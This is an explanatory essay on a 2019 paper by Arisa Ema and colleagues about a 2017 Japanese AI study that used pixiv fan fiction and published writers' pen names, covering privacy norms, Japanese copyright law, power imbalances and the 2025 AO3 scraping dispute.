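# Arisa Ema's paper on privacy, property and power in a dispute over fan fiction research

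## The fan fiction study of 2017 and the paper written about it

*Clarifying Privacy, Property, and Power*, by Ema, Komatani and colleagues, is a seven-page article about a dispute between AI researchers and writers of fan fiction in Japan. It appeared in March 2019 in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, a peer-reviewed journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and is free to read. The dispute began in May 2017 with a study in the proceedings of the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI). The study used sexually explicit stories from an open website as data for research on content filters, and the fan community around such stories objected.

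Arisa Ema is a scholar of science and technology studies at the University of Tokyo who works on the ethics and governance of AI. She and her ten co-authors belonged to Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility (AIR), a research group that brings together engineers and humanities scholars. One co-author, Takushi Otani, lists internet research ethics among his topics in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research.

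Ema and her co-authors treat the dispute as a value conflict, in which communities judge the same act by different values. In their abstract, they say they wanted to clarify privacy, which they call an abstract concept, and to change submission guidelines, the rules that conferences and journals set for submitted papers.

### Fan fiction and pixiv

Fan fiction is fiction by fans that uses the characters or world of an existing work. Writers usually share it for free and without formal permission from the original's owner. Noppe (2010), in *Dōjinshi research as a site of opportunity for Manga Studies*, classes it as a type of fanwork, along with fan-made manga, drawings and songs, and says it can be anything from a few dozen words to a novel in length. The Japanese term for derivative work like this is *niji sōsaku*, "secondary creation". Kawahara (2020), in *二次創作文化の集団論的検討*, a sociological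 study of the groups that form around it, describes fans who spend a good deal of money and time on these works and use them to communicate with one another.

The stories in the dispute came from pixiv, a Japanese website launched in 2007 where people post illustrations and fiction. *Pixiv as a Contested Online Artistic Space in-between Gift and Commercial Economies* (Watabe and Abe, 2016) describes it as a platform for amateur anime and manga artists. R-18 is the label for works restricted to readers aged 18 or over.

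Most of the stories were boys' love, a genre about romance between male characters. Its most devoted female readers and writers call themselves *fujoshi*, a self-mocking name. Okabe (2008), in *腐女子のアイデンティティ・ゲーム*, describes the fanzines they draw and read as "an underground hobby", and they did not expect to appear in the proceedings of an engineering conference.

### What the 2017 study did

The 2017 study belongs to research on filters that keep harmful material away from minors. It started from the familiar problem that people who write about sex online often avoid the words a filter would catch. They mask a character in the middle of a word, or they use an innocent word in a sexual sense (the researchers' own example was "banana"). A human reader can work out the meaning from the surrounding text and the type of website, but a filter can't do this with a word list alone. Adding "banana"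 to the list would also block conversations about fruit.

Earlier Japanese work had gone beyond single words. Some filters scored pairs of words that tend to occur together, and others looked at the grammatical links between phrases. The researchers thought the word-pair filters would probably struggle with single sentences, since they classified a whole page or site. They also thought the grammatical filters would probably miss metaphor, because these relied on people using words in ordinary ways. They wanted a filter that worked sentence by sentence, removing the harmful parts of a text and leaving the rest for anyone to read.

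The four-page paper reports only a first step, a count by hand of the ways writers produce explicit sentences. The researchers took the ten top-ranked R-18 novels from one week in October 2016, eight of them boys' love and two about opposite-sex couples. They split the text at punctuation marks and symbols, which gave 7,009 sentences. One member of the team judged 3,199 of these, a little under half, to be related to obscene expression, and sorted them into four classes based on each sentence's wording and the passage it appeared in.

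| Class | Surrounding passage | Sexual wording in the sentence | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obscene | Direct | 615 |
| 2 | Obscene | Indirect (metaphor or masked words) | 575 |
| 3 | Not obscene | Direct | 8 |
| 4 | Obscene | None | 2,130 |

(The classes add up to more than 3,199 because a sentence could belong to two of them at once.)

Two thirds of the sentences had no sexual wording and were counted only because of their context. A filter that searches for listed words would miss these sentences, however long its list. The researchers concluded that a dictionary of obscene words could deal only with class 1. For indirect wording, they suggested checking how many harmful words appear in the neighbouring sentences, or whether the ambiguous word often appears alongside such words. The eight sentences of class 3 mostly came just before a story turned to sex, so a filter might look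 for signs of that change. For class 4, it would first have to identify the kind of scene, then look for telling words or combinations of words.

The figure of 2,130 is partly a result of how the researchers defined the classes. Once a reader has marked a passage as a sex scene, a sentence in it with no sexual wording can count as class 4 because of its surroundings, so long scenes will tend to produce many such sentences. The researchers also took the figure as evidence that obscene writing works largely through context and metaphor. The claim about context is reasonable, but the figure doesn't support the claim about metaphor, since metaphors belonged in class 2, which was much smaller.

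The figure also depends on one person's reading, which no second reader checked. The researchers acknowledged this weakness for class 3, where they expected people to disagree, and proposed a survey. They also made an arithmetic error, since they report classifying every sentence, but the four classes for one story add up to 132 when the total is 150. The main result does not depend on a single story, however. One long story supplied 942 of the 2,130 sentences, but without it the share is still two thirds, and class 4 was the largest class in eight of the ten stories. As a pilot, the count supports the modest claim that word lists are not enough. The study became notorious because of different objections.

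### The dispute

The harm came from how the researchers documented their data. A table in the paper listed each story's web address and its writer's pen name, and the text quoted explicit sentences to illustrate the classes.

The researchers had ordinary professional reasons for listing their sources. A list lets other people check the work, and scholars who quote are supposed to name the source. JSAI's notes for conference authors, *人工知能学会全国大会における投稿論文を執筆する際に注意すべき事項*, include that duty, along with a duty to handle information about living individuals so that nobody can identify them, even when the information comes from other people's published works. (The notes are undated and may be later than the dispute.) The two duties rarely conflict when the source is a commercially published novel, but they do when it is amateur erotica under a pen name, and the 2017 study met the first at the expense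 of the second. The analysis didn't need the names, because each story had a number and the researchers reported their results by number alone.

The conference ran from 23 to 26 May 2017 in Nagoya, according to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's programme booklet, *JSAI 2017* (2017). The paper was online by 24 May, the second day. Osawa, Ema and colleagues (2018) call what followed a "flaming" in *It's Public, and also Private*. In Japan the term covers any burst of angry comment on the internet, whether or not the anger is justified.

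The dispute concerned the purpose of the research as well as the table of names. Ema and her co-authors list that purpose among the questions they debated, and a fan writer could easily object to it. The researchers opened their paper with a list of harmful kinds of information, which included adult material along with illegal content, discrimination, violence and gambling. They named pixiv as one of the places where harmful information appears. A writer who had labelled a story R-18 had already marked it as unsuitable for minors, but the researchers used the story as an example of what minors need protection from.

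The researchers could reasonably defend their choice of topic and material. Anyone who wants to build a filter for explicit text must study explicit text, and fiction that its own writers have labelled as adult is an obvious place to find some. The stories were a source of examples, and nothing in the design required anyone to use the finished filter on fan fiction. A filter that worked sentence by sentence would also be less harsh on writers than one that blocked whole pages. But this defence does not cover the decision to print addresses and pen names, which the filter did not need.

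Although the dispute was about AI and online data, the study was small. The researchers read ten popular stories and counted sentences. Nobody trained a model on the stories or collected them in bulk, so an objection to machine learning in general would not apply here. Nor would the defence that individual writers can't be picked out in a large dataset, because there were only ten stories and they appeared in a table.

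### From the dispute to the 2019 paper

At JSAI's 2018 annual conference, a year after the study was presented there, ten of the eleven authors gave a first analysis of what had gone wrong with it. Osawa and colleagues began from what they call social sensing, the use of text that people post online as a public source for analyzing human activity. They accepted that the stories were public but held that sensitive areas of creative work still raise a privacy problem, and they set out to write new guidelines for research on online material. Engineers worked with scholars from the humanities, including law and ethics, and the participants identified the ethical, legal and social issues within their own expertise.

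The 2019 paper's title added property and power to privacy. Ema and colleagues also wrote that fan writers are "a vulnerable community with a weak legal position", partly because their stories borrow from works that other people own. According to the abstract, the researchers debated whether the purpose of the 2017 study was ethically acceptable, how ethical values and technical systems could fit together, and what ethical, legal, social and educational lessons would suit the governance of AI.

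Ema and her co-authors write in the abstract that the use of the stories violated a right of the fan community, which reads more like a finding than a report of a debate. They add the word "unconsciously", which suggests that they attribute the violation to ignorance rather than malice. They do not name the right in the abstract, but their title offers two candidates, privacy and property, which would lead to rather different remedies. Removing the pen names and addresses would largely remedy a breach of privacy, but if the writers had a claim over the use of the stories themselves, the researchers might have needed to ask them first.

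## Whether openly posted fan fiction could still be private

If the right in question was privacy, it is hard to establish because the writers had posted the stories on a public website themselves. Much of the disagreement is about what people permit when they post a story.

### What posting a story permits

An engineer would naturally judge whether the stories were private by who could read them. Anyone who registered with pixiv as an adult could read all ten, and they topped the site's weekly ranking. The researchers didn't break into anything, and they collected no legal names or facts about the writers' lives. Studying publicly posted text is also common in many fields. Dym and Fiesler (2020), in *Ethical and privacy considerations for research using online fandom data*, note that many ethics boards at American universities don't treat collecting public data as research on human subjects,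 because it typically involves no direct contact with people and no identifying information. An engineer who asked only whether the stories were public was applying much the same test, although a table of pen names and web addresses is hard to describe as free of identifying information.

A fan writer would describe the same website as a place with customs. The writers used pen names and wrote for readers who knew the genre and had gone looking for it. Fans follow such customs even on open platforms. On Twitter, for instance, many *fujoshi* state in their profiles that they are over 18, and some greet strangers before following them. Busse (2018), in *The Ethics of Studying Online Fandom*, uses the term "layered publics" for treating a shared space as private even though outsiders can get in. On this view, exposure to outsiders harmed the writers, and that exposure could extend beyond the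 story. As Busse points out, a link to a story can bring strangers to the writer's other posts, which may contain personal details meant for a handful of readers.

An ethicist would distinguish access from consent. People who talk on a train accept that strangers may overhear them, but they haven't agreed to let a stranger print the conversation. Ema and colleagues similarly argue that the boundary between public and private information is ambiguous, because users may not know that others will use their content openly, or may not have agreed to it. For the pixiv writers, the lack of agreement seems the stronger argument. Someone who chooses a pen name and an R-18 label presumably knows that strangers will read the story, but had little reason to expect it to appear in an engineering paper.

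Osawa and colleagues titled their paper "It's Public, and also Private". The title is contradictory if privacy means secrecy, but it makes sense if privacy also depends on where information goes after someone has shared it.

### One story's move from pixiv to a conference paper

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of this kind, called contextual integrity. In her view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Designing for the Privacy Commons* (2021) lists the five things a complete norm specifies: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is, and on what condition it may pass. For example, if a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence and the doctor tells the patient's employer, the recipient has changed and the doctor has broken the condition of confidentiality.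 The patient has lost privacy even though the illness was never a complete secret.

Neither Ema and colleagues nor Osawa and colleagues name this theory in their abstracts, so the comparison below is not theirs. It does fit their claim that a text can be open to all and still raise a privacy problem. For one of the ten stories, the move looks like this:

| | On pixiv | In the conference paper |
|---|---|---|
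| Sender | The writer | The three researchers |
| Recipient | Registered adults, mostly readers of the genre | Anyone who opened the paper |
| Subject | Fictional characters | The story's writer, under a pen name |
| Type of information | A story | Pen name, web address, subgenre and a count of obscene sentences |
| Condition | R-18 label; the writer can delete the story | No age check; the writer can't delete the entry |

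The fan writers' complaint concerns the change of recipient, but the change in the subject and type of information matters too. The stories on pixiv were about their characters, while each row in the researchers' table was about a writer. *Study of Harmful Expressions Filtering Focusing on Word's Meaning*, the 2017 paper by Omi, Nishihara and Yamanishi, also reported something that had not existed on pixiv, which was the share of sentences in each story that the researchers judged to be related to obscene expression. It ranged from 12% to 97%. Because the list of writers used the same story numbers, a reader could look up how obscene the researchers had found a particular writer's work. The researchers had not collected private facts, but they had produced a new fact about each writer that the writer might well have wanted to keep from strangers.

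The stories were behind an age restriction on pixiv, but the researchers quoted sentences from them, some very explicit, in a paper with no age restriction, which was odd for research on protecting minors.

A change in the flow of information isn't always wrong. A newspaper review also takes a novel to new readers and tells them something about its author. Under Nissenbaum's theory, a flow that breaks an established norm is presumed to be a violation, but people can defend it by appealing to the purposes of the setting or to wider moral and political values. Protecting minors is one such value, and it could justify reading the stories and counting their sentences, though hardly printing the names.

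According to *Designing for the Privacy Commons*, however, contextual integrity takes the norms of a setting as given and leaves open who has the authority to decide them. This matters in the pixiv dispute because the engineers also had a norm, that public text is fair material for research. Preferring the fans' norm requires at least some evidence that fans share it.

### What fans expect of researchers

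The largest body of evidence comes from Dym and Fiesler. They interviewed 25 fans by voice or text message, most for about an hour, then used themes from the interviews to design a survey. They recruited on Tumblr and Twitter and got answers from 4,117 adults who read or wrote fan fiction.

Fewer than 10% of those who answered a question about names used their real name in online fandom. Dym and Fiesler also asked which of several privacy concerns the respondents shared:

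| Concern | Share |
|---|---|
| People in my real life finding out about specific content I read, make or share | 34.5% |
| Other fans learning my real name or identity | 22% |
| People in real life learning that I am a fan | 18% |
| Exposure of another identity, such as sexual orientation | 14% |
| No concerns | 6.7% |

(With the "other" answers, which came to less than 5%, the shares add up to about 100%. The question seems to invite more than one answer, so these may be shares of all answers rather than of people. If so, each worry was more common than the table suggests, and so was having none.)

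The most common worry closely matches the situation of someone who writes explicit fiction under a pen name. Only 235 of 3,985 fans (5.9%) said they had experienced a privacy violation in fandom, far fewer than feared one. This could equally mean that the fear is exaggerated or that pen names work, and the survey doesn't show which.

Some of the results weaken the fan writers' case. Respondents were more comfortable with academic research than with journalism, and with quantitative research than with qualitative. The 2017 study was academic and consisted mostly of counting. Also, 60% wanted credit under their pen name if researchers used their work, so printing a pen name would not harm every fan, and some would resent its omission.

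The fans' reasons make these results less awkward. About a third of respondents answered "it depends" to the question about credit, and their written answers showed that they cared a good deal about whether the research would benefit fandom. They were reluctant to appear in work that mocked or was harsh about fan fiction. A paper that treats a story as an example of harmful information is close to the kind of work they had in mind. Dym and Fiesler also think that fans prefer quantitative research partly because its reports are less likely to identify anyone, but the disputed paper did identify people. Most respondents would probably have objected to the table, though nobody asked them about a case like it.

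Many of the fans interviewed were less afraid of what researchers might do with their work than of how other fans might treat them afterwards. Some described campaigns of harassment against people because of the character pairings they liked. A research paper can therefore harm a writer by drawing hostile fans' attention to them, even if no employer or relative ever reads it.

Marsh and Lerner (2023), in *Privacy Norms of Transformative Fandom*, avoided the risk that a survey would suggest ideas to its respondents by studying what fans had already written to one another about their communities. The 62 documents they studied, from 2006 to 2022, came to 264,000 words and included 1,609 comments. The fans rarely used the word "privacy", but they argued at length about connecting pen names to legal names, when to share a link to someone's work, and what should happen to a story after its writer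 deletes it. This is good evidence that such norms exist and that researchers didn't invent them. It is weaker evidence of how many fans hold them, since Marsh and Lerner picked essays that dealt with privacy or community boundaries, and people who write such essays probably care more about the rules than most fans do. Busse suspects that some of the older norms no longer apply as fan fiction becomes mainstream.

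None of this evidence is specifically Japanese. Dym and Fiesler's 25 interviewees were mostly white, female and living in the United States, and 21 identified as LGBTQ. The survey sample was similar. Marsh and Lerner drew mainly on Tumblr and on journal sites such as LiveJournal and Dreamwidth. *Precarious But Active*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), covers a genre closer to that of the pixiv stories. They interviewed ten Chinese-speaking women outside China, all of whom read fan works about queer couples, and collected 153 posts and comments from two Chinese social media sites. These fans took part in public communities and relied on obscurity and anonymity for protection, much as the pixiv writers seem to have done. But the Chinese state censors explicit and queer fiction and has arrested writers for it, so these fans have reasons to hide that writers in Japan don't. The best evidence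 of a norm on pixiv itself is the protest of May 2017, but it doesn't show how many writers were unconcerned.

### Whether researchers should have to ask

If posting a story isn't consent, the simplest remedy is to require researchers to ask for it. The usual objection is that such a rule would stop most research on online text. Kurita, in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, considers a similar requirement for AI developers who gather text from the web. They would have to decide whether each item was copyrighted or contained sensitive personal information, find the person concerned and get permission, and the cost could be prohibitive. Kurita also raises the worry that frequent, detailed requests would turn consent into an empty formality.

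Getting permission can be hard even for small studies, because fans change their pen names, leave fandom, die or don't answer messages. Busse gives the example of a fan's romance set in the aftermath of the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Hundreds of fans criticised it as racist, and the writer took down her journal and disappeared from the internet. The argument was part of a change in how fans talked about race, but a strict permission rule would probably keep it out of any history. Busse helped to write a journal policy that strongly recommends asking permission, and now doubts whether even that recommendation should stand.

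These are good objections to a universal rule, but they do little to defend the 2017 study. The researchers had ten recent stories and a link to each, so they could have written to all ten people. If one had refused, the eleventh story in the ranking would presumably have worked just as well.

Dym and Fiesler recommend that researchers ask permission where practical, and otherwise paraphrase, leave out names and collect only the data the analysis needs. Marsh and Lerner did not ask the essayists for consent, but they paraphrased them and did not identify the essays. Paraphrasing matters because searching for a quotation can reveal its author even when the name is left out. Dym and Fiesler cite an analysis of medical research in which 72% of the articles quoted a tweet, and the quotation led back to the user 84% of the time.

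The researchers could have done most of this with little loss to the filter study. They could have reported combined totals for all ten stories and kept their main result. Paraphrase would have worked less well because they were studying the exact wording, but they could have made up examples, as they did with "banana". They would also have needed to describe their sample more vaguely. Even without the table, anyone with access to the old ranking could work out the list of writers from the description "the top ten R-18 novels of a particular week".

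Such precautions would address most of the complaint about exposure, but they would not satisfy a writer who objected to any use of the story in research on harmful content, even with its source hidden. That writer wants a say in how the work is used, which is closer to a claim of ownership than of privacy.

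## Who owned the stories and who could object to their use

Copyright, the obvious basis for such a claim, gave the pixiv writers little say over research, because it restricts copying and distribution rather than reading and because Japan's Copyright Act has exceptions. Writers in Japan do own the copyright in their work from the moment they write it, without registering anything, and a fan writer owns whatever original expression the story adds to its source.

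### What the researchers could do without permission

Article 32 of the Act lets anyone quote a published work for purposes such as research, provided the quotation follows fair practice and goes no further than its purpose justifies. Under JSAI's notes for conference authors, the quotation has to be necessary, and readers must be able to see where it begins and ends. Omi and colleagues quoted four sentences, one for each of their classes. The fan fiction writers could have argued that made-up sentences would have worked too, but four sentences out of 7,009 is not much, and a court would probably have accepted them.

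Since 2010, Article 47-7 had also allowed copying for computer analysis. It applied to anyone who used a computer to extract elements such as language from a large number of works, or from some other large body of information, and analysed them statistically. Companies could rely on it as well as universities, and the article gave copyright owners no way to opt out. It would suit a project that trained a filter on thousands of stories better than the 2017 study, with its count by hand. But the study barely needed this exception:

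| What the researchers did | Did they need permission? | Did copyright law require them to name the writer? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the stories and counted sentences | No | No |
| Copied the text to split it into sentences | Not if Article 47-7 applied | No |
| Quoted four sentences | Not if Article 32 applied | Yes, under Article 48 |
| Listed web addresses and pen names | No | No |

The list of addresses and pen names did the most to expose the writers, and copyright protects neither.

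The law has since become more favourable to researchers. Article 30-4, in force since 1 January 2019, replaced the old rule on computer analysis. It lets people use a work by any method, to the extent necessary, if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it or to let others enjoy them. Data analysis is a listed example, and it no longer has to be statistical or involve a computer. An engineer who copies erotica only to count its sentences is therefore fairly safe under the new rule.

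The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the kind of work and how it is used. Lawyers usually look for harm to the market for the work, which is hard to show for a story its writer gives away.

Some artists think the present law is too permissive. *AI画像生成とその課題* (Office of Taro Yamada, 2023) collects public comments on AI image generators for a presentation on copyright by Yamada, a Diet member. One commenter called the Copyright Act, as in force since January 2019, insufficient and ambiguous. Others objected that developers used their pictures without permission and gave nothing back. Before generative AI was common, the pixiv writers made a similar complaint about a study that did not generate any content.

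### When credit does harm

The duty to name a source exists mainly for the author's benefit. Under Article 48, someone who quotes a work must generally give the author's name as it appears on the work, which for a pixiv story is the pen name. A researcher who left it out could look like a plagiarist. But the fan writers worried about researchers including it, because the pen name connected a story to everything else they had posted.

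Black and Jacobs (2025), in *Fans and AI*, describe norms in fandom of getting permission, crediting sources and not making money from fan fiction. But giving a writer's pen name, which is a compliment among fans, can expose the writer when it appears in a paper about harmful text.

Article 19 of the Act lets authors decide whether their name appears with a work, and under which name. Anyone using the work may credit the author by the name already on it unless the author has said otherwise. A pixiv writer could therefore have asked the researchers not to print the pen name, but only after learning about the study, which the researchers had no legal duty to tell anyone about.

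The duty to credit is also a poor defence of what the researchers printed. They gave no story number with any of the four quotations, so a reader can't tell from the paper who wrote each one. The quotations can come from at most four stories, so at least six of the ten writers appeared in the table without being quoted. The table described the data but didn't cite sources for the quotations. The researchers even masked an explicit word in one quotation, out of delicacy, but printed the pen names in full.

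If the researchers had invented their examples, they would have had no legal duty to name anyone. Scientific custom would still have favoured listing the data, but it is easier to make exceptions to a custom than to a statute.

### Why fan writers rarely go to law

If a writer thought the quotations went too far and wanted to sue, their own story would come under scrutiny because it borrowed from someone else's work.

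Kohyama argues in *Do We Need to Introduce Fair Use Regulations in Japan?* that many fan works in Japan are illegal, but nobody questions them because the copyright owners don't complain. Publishers rarely sue their own fans, who help keep a series popular. Publishers may also benefit from the large market in fan-made comics at Comiket, a twice-yearly fair in Tokyo that draws about 500,000 people. Many have posted rules online that are strict about pirated copies but generally supportive of fan activity.

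Criminal law also leaves the choice to the owners. When the dispute broke out, prosecutors could not bring a case for ordinary copyright infringement unless the owner filed a complaint. Japan changed the law at the end of 2018 so that prosecutors can act without a complaint against some kinds of piracy. They can do so only if the offender sells the work or means to harm the owner's interests, has left the work unaltered, and unreasonably harms the profits the owner could expect. Fan fiction changes its source, so Kohyama expects the new rule not to cover it.

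Prose fan fiction may be legally safer than Kohyama's general statement suggests. In a 1997 case about Popeye, Japan's Supreme Court held that a character, apart from the pictures or words that express it, is not a copyrighted work. A story that takes names and personalities but no scenes or dialogue might therefore not infringe anything. Fan creators can also win in court, as in 2020, when the Intellectual Property High Court upheld damages for the creator of boys' love fan comics that a company had put on its websites without permission. The company argued that the comics were themselves infringing, but the court did not accept this as a reason to refuse the claim.

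The writers' legal position was weak, and they had no safe way to use the rights they did have. Suing usually means giving a legal name, which a pen name is meant to protect. It also draws attention to the story, and explicit fiction is probably among the fan work that publishers least want to be asked about. Kohyama writes that society accepts "cheerful, loving and respectful fan activities", and a publisher could easily decide that an R-18 story fails that standard. A publisher that felt obliged to respond might tighten its rules for every fan of the series, so one writer's lawsuit could do other writers a lot of harm.

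The United States has a more general defence called fair use, under which a court weighs the purpose of a use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. Japan considered something similar in 2009, but many members of the Diet opposed new limits on copyright and the proposal failed. Kohyama defends fan culture but doubts that fair use would work well in Japan, where courts have a smaller role in making law, and thinks the current arrangement lets owners respond flexibly. That is a reasonable defence of tolerance as a way for fans and publishers to live together, but it helps much less in a dispute with an outsider, because a publisher's tolerance protects fans only from the publisher.

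### Who had power over whom

Ema and colleagues are largely right that the fan writers had a weak legal position. Their claim that the writers were vulnerable needs a separate argument, because people with weak legal claims are vulnerable only if somebody can hurt them. The researchers could hurt the writers mainly because they had made every decision about the stories before the writers knew about the study.

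One of those decisions was what to call the stories. The Japanese title of Omi and colleagues' paper refers to *waisetsu* ("obscene") expressions, the same word used in Article 175 of the Penal Code, which makes it a crime to distribute obscene writing. They used the word loosely, writing that they would treat sexual expression as obscene expression, and they don't seem to have meant that the writers were criminals. But *waisetsu* can suggest that nobody should distribute a story, even to adults. A writer might reasonably object to that word appearing in a paper alongside their pen name and a link.

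The researchers also decided what the writers' style meant. They introduced the problem of indirect language with a case in which people had masked characters in online posts to advertise prostitution, then looked for indirect language in the pixiv stories. The masking helped to hide an illegal trade. A metaphor in a love scene is usually a stylistic choice, and these writers had little reason to hide what their work was because they had already labelled it R-18. This difference may not matter for a filter, which has to recognise the metaphor either way, but it matters to writers because the comparison makes an ordinary literary choice look like evasion.

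The researchers and the writers also differed in standing. The researchers belonged to a university and published in the proceedings of a national academic society. The writers were mostly anonymous, and Osawa and colleagues describe them as women. A woman who writes explicit fiction under a pen name may risk ridicule or worse if she answers a paper under her real name, and an academic audience may not take her seriously if she answers under her pen name. The writers also had no way to reply in the proceedings, where the researchers had described their work.

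Still, researchers need to be able to describe people's writing in terms that the writers dislike. Research on pornography, racist abuse or extremist propaganda would be nearly impossible if the people who wrote the material could veto how it was described. Even a sympathetic study of fan fiction may conclude that some of it is badly written or demeaning. Keeping explicit text away from children is also a legitimate aim, and researchers who pursue it should be able to call the text explicit. A rule that protected "vulnerable communities" from unwelcome labels would require someone to decide which communities qualified, and powerful people would claim that theirs did.

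The researchers' critics also had power once the paper was online. The first author, a member of the university's graduate school, was named on the paper, while most of his critics could remain anonymous. Each angry comment may have been fair on its own, but hundreds or thousands of them can harm a young researcher far more than the mistake warrants. Angry people online can also allege copyright infringement that the law doesn't support. Amano and Sumiya, in *著作権についてのSNS炎上の傾向分析*, collected about 1,400 Twitter posts from a 2023 controversy over a Japanese government poster. Many of the posts alleging copyright infringement came early, while people who denied any infringement had also been looking at posts by experts. The poster case did not involve fan fiction, but the 2017 dispute also raised legal questions that an angry reader could easily get wrong.

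Still, public protest is often the only tool fans have, and it can work. Kohyama describes a 2022 case in which a YouTuber registered a trademark on the name of a well-known genre of fan videos. Fans campaigned online instead of suing, and the YouTuber soon applied to cancel the registration. It would be unfair to tell people they are too weak to go to court and then object when they complain in public.

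Research freedom is a good reason to let the researchers call the stories whatever they thought accurate, but that freedom did not depend on the table of names. Without the table, it would also have been much harder for a crowd to form around the paper.

But the table that exposed the writers also allowed them to find out about the study. If the researchers had removed every name and link, the ten writers would probably never have known that anyone had used their stories, so they could not have objected.

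### The Archive of Our Own scrape

In a much larger dispute in 2025, fan writers had a copyright claim that they could use. Archive of Our Own is a non-profit archive that fans created and run. The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time* reports that in early April a user called nyuuzyou copied 12.6 million stories from it and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, each entry contained the story's full text, title, tags and content warnings, along with the writer's username. In the announcement, nyuuzyou called the dataset "the most expensive dataset I've created so far" and thanked 100 followers.

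Anyone with the dataset could search it for a username, so the writers were not anonymous despite its size. Writers also searched by username to find out whether they were in it. According to The Verge, a Tumblr user built a search engine for this purpose, and hundreds of people posted furious reactions on the archive's Reddit forum.

Nyuuzyou had copied from seven sites, including the archive, according to *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an entry in the fan-run encyclopedia Fanlore. The entry is sympathetic to the fans, as its title shows. The sites and their users relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law of 1998. It lets copyright owners ask for the removal of infringing material without filing a lawsuit, as the Michigan Technology Law Review's *DMCA vs. Fair Use* explains. By 23 April, Hugging Face had disabled access to the datasets or they had been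 deleted. The page for the archive's dataset now has a notice that access is disabled, with a link to the takedown request.

The takedown was only partly successful. Fanlore records that nyuuzyou contested it and uploaded the datasets again, to a Chinese platform and to a personal website hosted in Russia. The Chinese platform removed them within hours, but the copies on the personal website stayed up, where an American notice could not in practice be enforced. Many writers responded by restricting their stories to registered users of the archive. This may keep out the next scraper, but it also keeps out casual readers and does nothing about existing copies.

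One Hugging Face user made a serious legal case for the dataset. The user pointed out that the archive's parent body, the Organization for Transformative Works, doesn't own the stories, and argued that it therefore had no right to send a takedown notice. The same user accepted that individual writers could send their own, but thought the dataset was fair use anyway. No court seems to have decided either point. If the objection about ownership is right, writers have to send formal notices themselves. These require a signature and contact details, so someone who publishes under a pen name has to give up some privacy to enforce a property right. Artfol, another of the seven sites, gave its artists template messages to send to nyuuzyou first, with a formal notice to follow if they got no answer.

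Another user made a more political defence, comparing the protest to attacking a local clinic out of anger at the pharmaceutical industry. On this view, the writers were punishing a small developer who worked in the open, while large AI companies concealed what they had copied. The argument has some merit. The writers could act against nyuuzyou because nyuuzyou had published a description of the data, just as the pixiv writers could act because of the table. But nyuuzyou had still copied 12.6 million stories, and other developers' secrecy is a better argument for disclosure than for leaving the dataset up.

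In *(Un)Creation*, Cisternino and Radillo (2025) argue that fans borrow to celebrate a work and build on it, while developers of generative AI take stories to make a product that will replace them. This is their answer to people who sometimes tell fan writers that they can't complain about copying because they copy too. The distinction is plausible for a commercial text generator but harder to apply to nyuuzyou's free dataset, although Cisternino and Radillo think that a difference in motive and culture remains even for non-profit projects. It hardly applies to the 2017 study, because a filter doesn't write stories and so can't compete with writers. The pixiv writers' complaint therefore has to rest on how the researchers described and exposed them.

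Fans did not oppose research in principle. The Organization for Transformative Works says in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that it has no policy against responsible data collection, such as that done by academic researchers.

The scrape only partly supports the explanation from power. Nyuuzyou had no university or academic society and was as pseudonymous as the writers, so the copying did not depend on institutional standing. But like the 2017 researchers, nyuuzyou could act first and leave the writers to find out later. The writers of 2025 were better placed to respond, partly because they had an organisation behind them and partly because nyuuzyou had copied whole stories, which copyright is designed to prevent.

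Copyright would help much less against a dataset that leaves out the stories. *Archive of Our Own (AO3) Fanfiction Metadata Archive Dataset*, by yrtsk, offers information about some 13 million works on the archive for research and for training language models. yrtsk stresses that it contains "only metadata and identifiers". The table in the 2017 study was the same general kind of list, with ten rows.

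## The case-study method and the rules it was meant to change

Ema and colleagues hoped their analysis would change rules for authors. Such a rule could have kept the table of pen names out of the 2017 study. Their method was to discuss this one dispute with colleagues from other fields, in a group already set up for such discussions.

### How the group worked

AIR has had a website since 2014. *Dialogue Platform and Value Synthesis for AI Ethics and Systems*, Ema's report on a grant that ran from 2015 to 2017, describes how AIR brought AI researchers together with scholars from the humanities and social sciences. Specialists in science communication and policy acted as a bridge between them.

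A second project began in November 2016 with money from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public funding body. It was meant to help people notice values that differ from their own before a technology comes into wide use. According to JST's *Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility*, a web page about the project, people's values have formed silos, and "unanticipated conflicts and flame-wars arise" when communities meet. The fan fiction dispute broke out six months after the project began, at a conference in the field of some of its members.

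The group also interviewed people about farming AI and service robots, recorded the memories of researchers from the AI boom of the 1980s, and built software that displays a discussion as it happens. Hattori and Osawa, two of the engineers among the paper's authors, worked on the software. Kanzaki was responsible for research on the idea of value, and Akiya for the field visits and interviews. The other authors included two philosophers, Saijo and Kukita, and an anthropologist, Kubo. Osawa and colleagues also list law among the participating fields, although none of the eleven authors worked in a law faculty at the time.

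Discussing a real case helps people from different fields see where they disagree. An engineer and an ethicist can both say they respect privacy and not realize they mean different things by it until they look at an actual table of pen names. Engineers are also more likely to accept a rule that other engineers helped work out.

In November 2017, four members presented an analysis of the dispute to Japan's society for science and technology studies. According to the project's report for fiscal 2017, the group discussed whose data it was and what privacy and legal problems followed from using it without asking. Asking whose data it was is more useful if it means asking who should have a say in how others use it. Ownership settles little here, since copyright did not cover the list of pen names.

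The same report lists the forthcoming article as a case study on the "Value Conflict of a Fan Fiction Research Paper". The published title instead describes a conflict "Between Communities". This is more favourable to the three researchers because it no longer centres on their paper. It also makes the two sides sound more equal than they were.

### What one dispute can show

A single case can show that two values conflict and how, but not how often. This dispute became known because the writers found the paper and protested. Studies of online text that nobody noticed, or that the people studied liked, provoke no flaming to analyse. A conference could not learn from this case whether one paper in ten needed an ethics check, or one in ten thousand.

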